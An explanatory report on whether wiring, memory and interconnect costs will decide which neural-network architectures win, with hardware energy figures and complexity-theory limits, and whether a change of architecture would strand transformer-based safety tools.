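# Will wiring and interconnect costs decide which AI architectures win, and would that strand safety work built for transformers?

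## The question, the machines and the model architectures

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan for what each part computes and where it sends the results. Most large language models are transformers or close descendants of them. In a transformer, every word of a text can draw directly on every earlier word. To make this possible, the numbers that make up the model and the intermediate results stored for the text so far must move from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. They travel over wires, optical links and switches, which engineers call the interconnect, and moving them often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic itself.

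Two claims start from that fact. The first is that the cost of moving data will decide which architecture dominates, and will favour designs whose parts exchange data mostly with nearby parts. The second is that if another architecture wins, safety work built on transformers will no longer be useful, including tools for inspecting a model's internals and methods for monitoring the reasoning it writes out.

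The first claim, that wiring and interconnect costs will decide which architectures win, holds only if moving data makes up a large share of what a frontier model costs to train and run. A rival architecture must also reach the same ability while moving less data, or moving it less far, and engineers must be unable to get the same saving by building better links or trimming the transformer. Finally, model builders must act on the saving, even though they also have to consider training data, software and existing expertise. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for AI and hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) call data movement the primary bottleneck and a direct reason to develop models that keep their traffic local. But they also expect optical links to offer bandwidth and latency that hardly depend on distance, which would suit models that rely on fast global communication. If such links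 arrive at a reasonable price, the first claim becomes much weaker.

The second claim, that a new architecture would strand safety work built for transformers, holds only if a safety method relies on some feature that transformers have and the successor lacks, and if refitting the method is impossible or too slow to matter. There is a partial precedent. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out to reverse-engineer transformers, they had an earlier project on image-recognition networks to guide them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that many details of the transformer forced them to take a rather different approach. They kept the earlier project's aim but had to change a good part of its method.

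Either claim can be true without the other. Wiring costs might push every laboratory to a new design on which existing safety tools still work after a little refitting. Or laboratories might change architecture for an unrelated reason, such as getting more out of each stored parameter, and lose a safety method in the process.

### Where data moves

An AI chip does most of its arithmetic in units that multiply matrices, which sit beside a small, fast on-chip memory. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter on Google's AI chips in the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, traces the data through a single multiplication. Pieces of a weight matrix move from main memory to on-chip memory and then into the multiplying unit, and the results move back out piece by piece. This movement inside the chip is the first level of data movement.

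The second level is the link between the chip and its main memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can read over this link. Some sources, such as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, count traffic over this link as traffic within the chip. This report separates the two because a large model's weights do not fit in on-chip memory and have to cross the link repeatedly.

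Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* describes three more levels of connection beyond the single chip. Scale-up connects the chips within a rack, mostly over copper, so closely that they behave like one large processor with one shared memory space. Scale-out connects racks within a data centre. The machines exchange packets, and the main concern is jitter, the variation in delay, because one late packet holds up all the chips that are waiting to proceed together. Scale-across connects data centres at different sites, for jobs that need more power than one site can supply.

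Four quantities matter at each level, and spending money on one doesn't necessarily improve the others. Bandwidth is how much data gets through per second. Latency is how long the first byte takes to arrive. Energy per bit is the energy used to move each bit, which adds to the power bill and the heat. Room for wires is the physical space available for attaching links to the chip.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides running a language model into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic is often the limit. In decode, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Latency becomes the problem once a model is too big for one chip, because the chips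 then send each other small messages very often during decode. More bandwidth does not help a small message that spends most of its time in transit. Ma and Patterson suggest network layouts that give up some bandwidth to reduce the number of hops.

Energy per bit limits how much traffic a building can power and cool, and it also affects the choice between copper and optical links. Copper uses little energy over short distances but needs stronger drivers as the line gets longer, whereas an optical link uses power for its light source before it moves any data. Geometry limits the room for wires. On a flat chip, the connections to memory sit along the edge, which designers call the shoreline, and once it is full, spending more can't add another connection. Stacking memory and logic vertically gets around this limit by running connections through the face of the chip, but a stack is harder to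 cool.

### The architectures

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts: a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At position *i* a head adds to the residual stream the vector

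W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position *j* (the current position or an earlier one). The matrices W_V and W_O, fixed in training, determine what the head copies. The weights A_ij determine where it copies from, and the head computes them afresh for each text by matching a "query" from position *i* against a "key" from position *j*. In "Marta lent Ines a book, and later Ines thanked", a head at the last word can match the key for "Marta" and bring that name forward as the likely next word. The token after that will need the same keys, and the same "values" W_V·x_j, so the model stores them all in a KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one.

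A mixture of experts (MoE) is usually a transformer in which many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single one in a layer. A router sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses from 256 experts. Suppose it picks experts 7 and 90 for the word "thanked", and they sit on different chips. The vector for "thanked" must then travel to both chips, and the results must travel back before the layer can combine them. The same happens with other experts in the next MoE layer. The model can grow without a matching growth in arithmetic per token, but Ma and Patterson say that running it takes additional memory and communication.

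A nonlinear recurrent network replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token by h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). Here x_t is the current input and f is a nonlinear function, for instance one that mixes the numbers with a matrix and then sets every negative result to zero. A simple example is a counter that adds 1 for an opening bracket, subtracts 1 for a closing one and never drops below zero. On the input ")(" it stays at 0 and then rises to 1. If two processors took one bracket each and added their changes, −1 and +1, they would get 0, because the sum ignores the floor at zero. There is a way to combine partial results correctly for a counter this simple, but nobody knows a compact way to do it for a state of thousands of numbers that are mixed and clipped at every token, so the steps ordinarily run one after another.

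That handicap is most serious in training, when the whole text is already available and a transformer can process all positions at once. One way around it is to treat all the steps as a single large system of equations and solve it by repeated approximation. *ParaRNN* (2025) presents this as overcoming the barrier, even at scale. *M²RNN* (2026) calls the same family of methods impractical at scale because of the memory and computation they need. Whether the method works at scale is therefore unsettled, and "must run in sequence" describes only the plain method of computing one step at a time.

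A linear recurrent layer, such as Mamba or DeltaNet, also keeps a state of fixed size, but restricts the update to the form S_t = A_t·S_{t−1} + b_t, where A_t and b_t depend on the current token and never on the state. Two such steps in a row collapse into one step of the same form:

S_2 = (A_2·A_1)·S_0 + (A_2·b_1 + b_2)

If a running total halves at each token before the new input is added, and the inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 0, one processor can reduce the first two tokens to "divide by four and add 4" without knowing the starting total, while another reduces the last two to "divide by four and add 3". With a starting total of zero, the two steps combine to give 4, the same result as processing the tokens one at a time. Long texts can be split among many processors in the same way. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue from complexity theory in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*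 that the gap between linear and nonlinear networks is probably fundamental. Their argument rests on conjectures of the same kind as P ≠ NP.

A fixed-size state cannot hold everything. A linear layer compresses the past into a summary, and Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the model can then no longer look up individual past tokens directly. In the example above, you cannot tell from a total of 4 which four numbers produced it.

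Hybrid models restore some of that lookup by keeping full attention, with its KV cache, in a minority of their layers. The rest are linear recurrent. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, gives the example of Qwen3-Next, which repeats a group of three linear recurrent layers and one attention layer twelve times. Only 12 of its 48 layers therefore keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 36 still compress the text, and the attention layers can compensate for that compression but don't undo it.

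A looped transformer applies the same layers several times to a token before it emits the next one. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an example from Raschka, passes each token through 22 layers and then sends the result through the same 22 again, so it performs 44 layer applications but stores the weights of only 22. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) defines looping as a trade of extra computation for parameter reuse. Reusing the weights does not shrink the KV cache, because the vectors differ on the second pass and so do their keys and values. In the standard design described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), every pass keeps its own full cache.

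Whether looping saves data movement depends on the order of the loop. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an accelerator that repeats part of a layer while that part's weights are still on the chip, and fetches the next weights in the meantime. Nanbeige's loop goes through all 22 layers before it returns to the first, so the chip has to load the weights twice unless the whole stack fits in on-chip memory.

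The second claim depends largely on how one regards such a model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers two readings: "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights", or "one programme run repeatedly". On the first reading, tools made for transformers should carry over with little trouble. The second leaves more to check, because the same layer may do different work on different passes.

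A cellular model is the furthest from a transformer. It consists of identical units on a grid, and each unit updates its state from its own state and those of its neighbours, by a rule that all units share. The classic small case is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on itself and the cells to its left and right, which makes eight possible neighbourhoods and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Start Rule 110 with a single 1 in a row of zeros, and after one step the cell to its left is 1 as well; after another step, so is the next. Nothing can travel faster than one cell per step. In a neural cellular automaton, as Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) explain in their review *A New Kind of Network?*, a small trained network f replaces the handwritten rule and the states become vectors:

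s_{i,t+1} = s_{i,t} + f(neighbourhood of s_{i,t})

Training runs this update for many steps, compares the grid with a target and adjusts f.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. For example, a model asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 may try 5 and 5, find that their product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. People and monitoring software can read that text, so whether a new architecture would strand existing safety work depends partly on how much of its reasoning would happen outside the text.

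### Three meanings of "local"

Writers use "local" for at least three properties, and a design can have one without the others. A cellular model is local in space because each unit exchanges data only with its neighbours. A recurrent network is local in time because it passes only a fixed-size state from one token to the next. A looped transformer is local only in the loose sense that it repeats the same layers in depth. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call the repetition in depth vertical recurrence and the passing of a state along the text horizontal recurrence. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) treats the two as separate axes that a single model could combine.

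| Architecture | Neighbours only | Fixed-size state from token to token | Same layers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with or without experts | No | No | No |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | No | Yes | No |
| Linear recurrent layer | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid model | No | In most layers | No |
| Looped transformer | No | No | Yes |
| Cellular model | Yes | Not required | Yes |

Wiring costs affect each property differently. Locality in space shortens the wires, which reduces energy use, latency and the room they take up, but a message to the far side of the grid then needs many steps. Locality in time mainly reduces traffic between chip and memory, because the state stays the same size however long the text becomes. It does not shorten the connections inside a layer. In an ordinary recurrent network, any number in the state may influence any other at the next step, so the wiring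 is as dense as before. Repetition in depth reduces the number of weights a machine must store, but it reduces traffic only where the weights can stay in place between passes. An argument that wires favour "local" models may therefore be sound for cellular designs but have little bearing on looped ones.

A machine with only local links can still run a model that is not local. Google's TPU chips have direct links only to their nearest neighbours in a grid that wraps round at the edges, while GPUs within a group can reach one another through switches in a single hop. How To Scale Your Model says the neighbour-only layout is cheaper and simpler to wire, and can grow to larger sizes because the number of links per chip stays constant. Google still trains and runs transformers on it. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, and engineers divide the model so that this happens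 as rarely as possible. Pressure to keep wires short can therefore change the machine's layout and software without changing the model's architecture.

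## What theory says about the cost of long wires

The theoretical case for machines with short links rests on two physical limits. No signal travels faster than light, and a component that stores or processes a bit cannot shrink below some minimum size. In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) concluded that once engineers reach both limits, only machines with "neighborly interconnections" could keep growing without slowing down. An example is a square mesh, in which each processor links to the few around it. They call this view provocative because they expect real technology to approach the limits only gradually.

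The argument needs both premises. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) illustrates this with an infinite number of processors that all communicate with one server. They would all fit close to the server if each could be half the size of the one before, and distance wouldn't matter if signals were instantaneous. But if processors have a minimum size, N of them need a volume proportional to N, so the machine's radius grows at least as fast as N^(1/3), or N^(1/2) if the machine is flat. If signals also have a maximum speed, a message takes time proportional to that radius to cross the machine. So if any two processors must be able to exchange a message at every step, the steps must get longer as the machine grows.

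Memory access also slows as memory grows. Milani, in *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines*, a thesis that Bilardi supervised, puts the worst-case delay for reaching one of M bits in d dimensions at about M^(1/d). To keep the time per step constant, a designer has to fix the size of each module and the length of each link, then add more modules, which produces a mesh. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, found that a mesh of p processors can be more than p times as fast as one processor when parallel work is combined with keeping data close by.

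A network in which messages take few hops can still need long wires. In a hypercube of N = 2^n processors, each processor has n links and any message arrives within n hops, which is only 20 hops for a million processors. Vitanyi (1987) proved in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers (Revised & Expanded)* that the average link must be long. If the machine is packed into a ball of radius R, at least seven-eighths of the processors lie more than R/2 from any given one, and a route of at most n links has to cover that distance. A hypercube looks the same from every link, so shortening some links lengthens others. The average link is therefore at least 7R/(16n) long. The proof holds even if wires have no volume and can pass through one another, so it applies to optical links as well as copper. It depends on the hypercube's symmetry, so it does not extend to a binary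 tree, which also needs few hops but has most of its links near the leaves, where they can stay short.

Vitanyi wrote out the constants to answer the objection that such results matter only for enormous machines, but the numbers partly support that objection. Even with a sharper constant that Vitanyi gives in a footnote, the minimum average link length in a hypercube of 65,536 processors is less than the width of one processor. It is about two widths for a million processors and 13 for a billion. In the first version, from February 1987, Vitanyi wrote that the argument pointed "strongly" to meshes as the ultimate solution. By August, the wording had changed to say that meshes "may be" the solution.

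### How much traffic fits through the middle

Long wires cause delay, but a machine can also have too few wires to carry its traffic. If N processors form a flat square mesh, √N to a side, a line down the middle cuts √N links. If each link carries one vector per step in each direction, only √N vectors can cross that line each way per step. In a three-dimensional cubic mesh, a plane through the middle cuts N^(2/3) links.

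If every processor sends one vector to a random other processor, about a quarter of the vectors have to cross from left to right, which takes at least (N/4)/√N = √N/4 steps. With 1,024 processors, about 256 vectors share 32 links and need at least 8 steps. With 16,384 processors, about 4,096 vectors share 128 links and need at least 32 steps, so 16 times as many processors take four times as long. In three dimensions the time grows more slowly, as N^(1/3). Links that wrap around from one edge to the other, as on Google's TPUs, double the capacity of the cut but don't change the exponents.

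Thompson (1980), in *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, used this kind of cut to limit what a single chip can do, and the proof in *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI* (1984) takes only a few lines. Take a chip of length L and width W. In time T, a cut across the width carries at most W·T bits, and a cut along the length at most L·T. If a computation has to move I bits across either cut, then W·T ≥ I and L·T ≥ I. Multiplying the two gives

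A·T² ≥ I²

where A is the chip's area. To sort the same numbers in half the time, a chip already at this limit needs four times the area.

In Thompson's model, a bit can cross the whole chip in one unit of time. Jin, Williams and Young (2023), in *A VLSI Circuit Model Accounting For Wire Delay*, made the delay proportional to distance. On a flat chip, any function that depends on all n of its input bits then takes at least about n^(1/3) units of time, because only about t³ input bits can affect the output within time t: those from an area of about t², arriving over t time steps. Multiplying two n-bit integers takes longer, about n^(1/2).

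Fisher used similar reasoning in 1988 to show that a job that takes T steps when done sequentially still takes at least about T^(1/(d+1)) steps when spread over a d-dimensional grid of any size. Markov (2014) reviewed many physical limits on computing in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* and found most very loose but Fisher's reasonably tight. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) extends Fisher's limit to account for heat, which a machine can shed only through its surface.

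### Matrix multiplication and attention with short links

These limits are worst for computations that scatter data, and much of what a transformer does is matrix multiplication, which scatters very little. Kung and Leiserson pioneered a layout for it called a systolic array. To multiply A by B on a grid of cells, the rows of A enter from the left and the columns of B from the top, each starting one step after the one before it. Each cell multiplies the two numbers that reach it, adds the product to a running total, and passes the number from A to the right and the number from B down. The cell in row 1, column 2 gets a₁₁ with b₁₂, then a₁₂ with b₂₂, and so on until its total is that entry of the result. Each entry depends on a whole row of A and a whole column of B, but the wires only have to connect neighboring cells.

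*The spatial computer* (Gianinazzi, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2022) measures energy by counting one unit for each grid square a message crosses. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ units, the same order as the number of arithmetic operations. Rearranging n items on a square grid takes about n^(3/2) units, or √n per item, because in the worst case a large share of them have to cross most of the grid. Bilardi (2024), in the talk *Scalability of Architectures and Algorithms under Fundamental Constraints*, argues that as machines grow towards the physical limits, moving data comes to account for nearly all the resources used by "most computations". However, for some tasks, including matrix multiplication, a memory that accepts new requests while earlier ones are still in transit hides enough of the delay to keep the average time per instruction constant.

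Attention looks like a harder case, since every token can read from every earlier one. Suppose N processors form a ring, each holding one token. In a mesh with an even number of rows, links between neighbours are enough to form this ring. Each processor keeps its own query and passes keys and values round the ring. At every step it matches its query against the key that has just arrived, adds the weighted value to a running result and sends the pair on. The pairs can arrive in any order if the processor also keeps a running total of the weights and divides the result by it. After N steps every query has been matched against every key.

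Each processor has then passed on about N key-value pairs and done about N units of work, so the ratio of traffic to arithmetic is the same for a thousand tokens as for a million. The cut through the middle also has enough capacity. About N/2 pairs have to cross it in each direction, which would take a flat mesh about √N/2 steps, while the arithmetic takes N. As the machine grows, attention needs a smaller share of the cut's capacity.

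Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, built this scheme with a block of c tokens on each device. For vectors of width d, comparing one block of queries with one visiting block of keys and values takes 4dc² operations, and passing the visiting block on means sending 4cd bytes. If a device does F operations per second and its link carries B bytes per second, the transfer hides behind the arithmetic when

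4dc²/F ≥ 4cd/B, that is, when c ≥ F/B

One token per processor (c = 1) would therefore work only if the processor did no more than one operation for every byte its link could carry. Real chips do far more operations per byte, so they need larger blocks. According to Liu and colleagues, an Nvidia A100 needs blocks of about 1,000 tokens on fast links within a server and about 24,500 on the slower InfiniBand network between servers. The one-token case gives the right scaling, but a practical machine needs long texts and large blocks.

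With those, the method works well. On 32 A100s joined by InfiniBand, Liu and colleagues fitted a 7-billion-parameter model with a context of about 4 million tokens, against 128,000 for the best earlier method. They report that communication added negligible overhead. The model was an ordinary transformer with full attention, in which every token can draw on every other, yet each device exchanged keys and values only with the next and the previous one. So full attention does not require a direct wire between every pair of chips.

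### Expert routing

In a mixture of experts, by contrast, the communication delay grows with the size of the machine while the work per token stays fixed. If each processor again holds one token and the experts are spread over the machine, each token's vector has to travel to an expert that may be anywhere, and back again. This is close to the random exchange described earlier, so the delay grows about as N^(1/2) on a flat mesh and as N^(1/3) in three dimensions. In a large enough machine, the processors therefore spend most of their time waiting.

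Larger batches don't fix this. Doubling the number of tokens in routing doubles both the traffic and the arithmetic, so their ratio doesn't change, whereas doubling the block in ring attention doubles the traffic per step but quadruples the arithmetic. Wider experts do help, because they do more arithmetic for each number moved. An expert that takes in a vector of d numbers and has an inner layer of width h does about 4dh operations, and the machine moves about 2d numbers to and from it, which makes 2h operations per number moved. With a wide inner layer, quite a lot of the data movement can overlap with computation. Designers can also restrict each token to experts on nearby chips, as some model builders have done.

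Attention during training is therefore less exposed to wiring costs than expert routing is, even though attention looks like the most global part of a transformer. The exposure depends on how much arithmetic the machine does with each vector it moves a long way. An attention layer that selected only a few distant tokens for each query would do less arithmetic per vector moved, so its exposure would be closer to that of routing. A recurrent model with experts spread over many chips would have the same traffic as a transformer with experts spread that way, so long wires are a disadvantage for scattered experts in any architecture.

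### Generating one token at a time

Ring attention hides its traffic behind computation because each device uses every key it receives with a whole block of queries. By the rule above, this takes about 1,000 queries per key on an A100's fast links. During generation, each text has only one new token at a time, and therefore one query, so moving the KV cache round a ring would take far longer than the computation. Serving many users together doesn't help much, because each conversation has its own cache.

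It is better to move the query than the cache. The machine broadcasts the query to every processor that holds part of the cache, each computes a partial result, and the machine adds the results on the way back. Gianinazzi and colleagues show that broadcasting to n processors on a square grid, or summing over them, takes energy proportional to n, with a longest path of about √n. The total traffic is therefore modest, but the delay is a problem. With one cached token per processor, each processor does one unit of work and then waits for a round trip of about 2√n steps. This happens in every attention layer before the next token can begin.

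The machine can work on other conversations in the meantime, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't make any one reply faster. Using fewer processors shortens the distance data has to travel, but each processor then has to read a larger share of the cache from its own memory, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit. So according to the theory, a model with a fixed-size state has its clearest advantage when generating from long texts, because a small enough state can be stored next to the arithmetic units.

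### The "data gravity" model

Lee and Bruck (2026) try to put the energy argument into one number in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*. Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips and would gain if customers wanted computing done inside memory. Bruck is at the California Institute of Technology. Their constant G_d compares the energy of moving data with the energy of computing on it. They assume that the energy for moving a bit grows as a power β of the distance, with β between 1 and 3, and derive that placing computation beside its data cuts the energy by at least a factor of G_d^((β−1)/2). If G_d is 1,000 and β is 2, that factor is more than 30.

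The constant isn't well defined, because Lee and Bruck use three different ratios for it. They first define it as the energy of moving one bit one metre divided by the energy of one operation. In the proof, it is the total energy a workload spends moving data divided by the total it spends computing. Their headline range for current systems, 200 to 1,000, comes from dividing the energy of fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory by the energy of one operation. In the highest case, that is 1,300 picojoules divided by 1.31, or 992. This last ratio describes a workload only if it fetches new data for every operation. If a chip uses each fetched word in 1,000 operations, as large matrix multiplications allow, the fetch adds 1.3 picojoules to each operation, and the ratio falls to about 1.

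Lee and Bruck's formula is not very informative about savings either. They take the usual distance between processor and memory as one centimetre and the smallest possible as one micrometre. With those distances and the values above, their full expression gives a saving of about 1,000 times, so the factor of 30 is only a loose minimum. The match they see between that minimum and the gains from computing in memory is weak support for the formula. Their main example is a 20-fold efficiency gain reported by UPMEM, a company that puts processors in memory chips, but they also cite tests on UPMEM's actual hardware that found energy savings of 11 to 20 per cent on some database operations and a 58 per cent increase in energy use on others.

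The most important assumption here is that computation and data can always be brought together. Attention compares every query with every key, and a long text's keys cannot all be within a micrometre of every query, so some of the data must travel. The formula has no term for data that many distant processors need. Efficient computing inside memory would make transformers cheaper to run if it worked well for reading a KV cache, so it would not be a reason to give them up.

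### From the limits to real machines and models

The theory gives exponents, but an engineer cannot work out from an exponent alone at what size the wires start to dominate. Milani writes that modern machines are "still far from" the fundamental limits, though poor latency and bandwidth already have similar effects. Markov notes that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle, and Bilardi puts the bandwidth in and out of a chip at a hundredth to a thousandth of what can cross its middle. Part of that bandwidth gap comes from packaging and price, which engineers can improve, so only measurements on current hardware can show how much it limits performance. Jin and colleagues warn that no mathematical model captures every aspect of a real circuit.

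A cellular model with N cells on a flat grid needs on the order of √N updates to carry information from one corner to the opposite corner. These extra steps take the place of the delay in a transformer's long wires, so the local design saves something only if the task can do without most long-distance communication. The theorems assume that the function to be computed is given, but a neural network learns its function in training, and a network restricted to short links might learn a worse one. Researchers can only find out whether this happens for language by training such models and comparing them with transformers at equal cost.

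## What moving data costs in today's AI hardware

On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, reading a byte from memory takes far more energy than an arithmetic operation. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the chip's energy use from component measurements that another group published in 2025. One arithmetic operation in a matrix multiplication takes 0.70 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Reading a byte takes 12.7 pJ from the small memory beside the arithmetic units, 37.7 pJ from the larger cache that the whole chip shares, and 104.9 pJ from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is about as much as 150 operations. The model's average errors were 3 to 7 per cent when compared with the energy that A100s actually used to run language models.

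Operations outside the matrix units use about 13 pJ each, 18 times as much as those inside. An architecture that relies on many of them can use up some of the energy it saves on memory.

For the H100, Nvidia's next generation, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per operation and 93 pJ per byte, from the same 2025 measurements. Between the two chips, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by about a quarter and the energy for memory reads by only about a tenth, so reading a byte from HBM now uses as much energy as about 180 operations. Many papers still quote a table that Horowitz published in 2014. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review by Patel and Singh (2026), uses its figure of 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for fetching 64 bits. The same fetch takes about 840 pJ on an A100. Both memory and arithmetic have become more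 efficient since Horowitz's table, but fetching data still takes much more energy than computing with it.

Figures for the memory alone are much lower. *RPU* (2026), a design for a chip that runs reasoning models, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a recent type of HBM, while a read on the A100 uses 13.1 pJ per bit. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for the newer HBM4, 40 watts at 1,638 gigabytes per second, work out at about 3 pJ per bit. Most of the difference comes from handling the data on the processor chip, which uses 8.5 of the A100's 13.1 pJ, according to the breakdown by Karfakis and colleagues. The HBM itself uses the other 4.6.

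Wires account for part of that energy. *RPU* gives a figure of 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre for wires inside a memory die. At that rate, carrying a bit from one edge of an A100 to the other, about 29 millimetres, would take nearly 6 pJ. This is a rough estimate, because wires on a processor differ from those on a memory die, but it suggests that wire length accounts for a good part of the energy engineers attribute to memory.

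*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) compares copper with several kinds of optics for links between chips. Its authors work for Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects, so their figures for rival products warrant some caution.

| What the energy pays for | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix multiplication | 0.5–0.7 pJ | Vartziotis and colleagues; Karfakis and colleagues |
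| Reading a bit from memory beside the arithmetic units | 1.6 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| Reading a bit from the chip's shared cache | 4.7 pJ | Karfakis and colleagues |
| Reading a bit from HBM, including the path across the chip | 12–13 pJ | Vartziotis and colleagues; Karfakis and colleagues |
| Sending a bit to another chip in the same linked group | under 5 to 8 pJ | Bernadskiy and colleagues; Karfakis and colleagues |
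| Sending a bit through optics inside the chip's package | 12 pJ | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
| Sending a bit through a plug-in optical module | 21 pJ | Bernadskiy and colleagues |

Sending a bit over copper to a neighbouring chip takes less energy than reading it from the chip's own HBM, so moving data farther does not always take more energy. But copper works only over short distances. At 224 gigabits per second per lane, a passive cable reaches about one metre. At twice that speed, Bernadskiy and colleagues expect it to reach only tens of centimetres.

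### Bandwidth and the size of linked groups

Bandwidth falls at each step away from the processor. According to Patel and Singh, Nvidia's B200 reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second and exchanges data with other chips in its linked group at 1.8 terabytes per second. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the bandwidth of the ordinary network between groups at about 0.2 terabytes per second per chip. They put latency at 100 to 250 nanoseconds within a group and 2 to 10 microseconds between groups.

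The number of chips that fit in one group therefore matters. Nvidia's groups have 72 GPUs, and the company has announced switches for groups of 144 GPU packages in 2027. Huawei links 384 chips with plug-in optical modules, which use more power. Google's Ironwood TPU forms pods of 9,216 chips, but these use the neighbour-to-neighbour grid described earlier, which Bernadskiy and colleagues say can become congested with expert routing.

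Nvidia kept using copper to save power. A chip that sends 14.4 terabits per second uses 72 watts on its links at 5 pJ per bit, and 288 watts at 20 pJ per bit. Nvidia said in 2024 that plug-in optics would have needed 20 kilowatts for the links in one rack, out of the rack's total of 120 kilowatts.

### One user and sixty-four users

During decode, a dense model (one without experts) has to read all its weights for every token. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, a proposal to build a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits, works out the cost for 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. That makes 14 billion bytes, or 112 billion bits. At 20 pJ per bit, reading them takes

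112 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁻¹² = 2.24 joules per token

Li assumes 20 pJ for the memory used in phones and laptops, and *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives a similar figure for ordinary DDR memory. At the 11.7 pJ measured on an H100, moving the data for one token takes 1.3 joules. The arithmetic for one token, about 14 billion operations, takes only 0.01 joules at the A100's rate.

A chip can avoid most of this energy use per token by serving many users at once, which engineers call batching. It reads a weight and applies it to one token from each user before reading the next. With 64 users, the same 2.24 joules produce 64 tokens, or 0.035 joules each. On an A100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic use equal energy at about 150 users, as the ratio of 150 operations to a byte implies.

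The KV cache doesn't benefit, because each user has a different one. For Llama 3 8B, a model of about this size, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 0.54 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, which is more than the original model could handle. Reading these caches at Li's 20 pJ per bit takes the following amounts of energy.

| Joules per token for each user | 1 user | 64 users |
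|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 2.24 | 0.035 |
| Arithmetic on the weights | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reading the KV cache, 4,000 tokens | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reading the KV cache, 128,000 tokens | 2.75 | 2.75 |

With 64 users, reading the cache moves more data than reading the weights, even for a fairly short text. With long texts, it moves nearly 80 times as much. Long caches also make batching harder. Sixty-four caches of 17.2 gigabytes fill 1.1 terabytes, nearly the whole memory of six B200s. An operator who cannot spare that much has to serve fewer users together, so each user's share of the weight reads goes back up.

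The arithmetic figure for a single user is too low in practice, because matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and small batches fill most of each block with padding. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 serving Llama 3.1 8B could do up to 64 times more matrix arithmetic than the model needed, and that the padding used up to a fifth of the energy spent on activity. Larger batches remove this waste too.

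Engineers can also store each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy needed to read the weights in Li's example from 2.24 joules to 0.56, and Patel and Singh report that some methods do this with little loss of accuracy. The same approach shrinks the cache, and the model remains a transformer after both changes.

### Memory and latency as the limits on inference

Ma and Patterson of Google argue that this imbalance will get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth also rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory became much cheaper. Reasoning models produce long chains of thought one token at a time, which enlarges the caches and lengthens the wait for an answer. Of the trends Ma and Patterson list,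 only diffusion, in which a model drafts all the tokens together and then refines them, mainly needs more arithmetic.

High-bandwidth flash, one of four hardware remedies Ma and Patterson propose, would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory, with about ten times the capacity at the same bandwidth. A model would then fit on fewer chips, so less data would move between chips. By their rough figures, though, a flash stack might draw up to twice the power of an HBM stack, so the power saving would come from using fewer chips. Flash also wears out with repeated rewriting, so it would suit weights, which stay fixed while a model is in use, but not a KV cache, which changes with every token.

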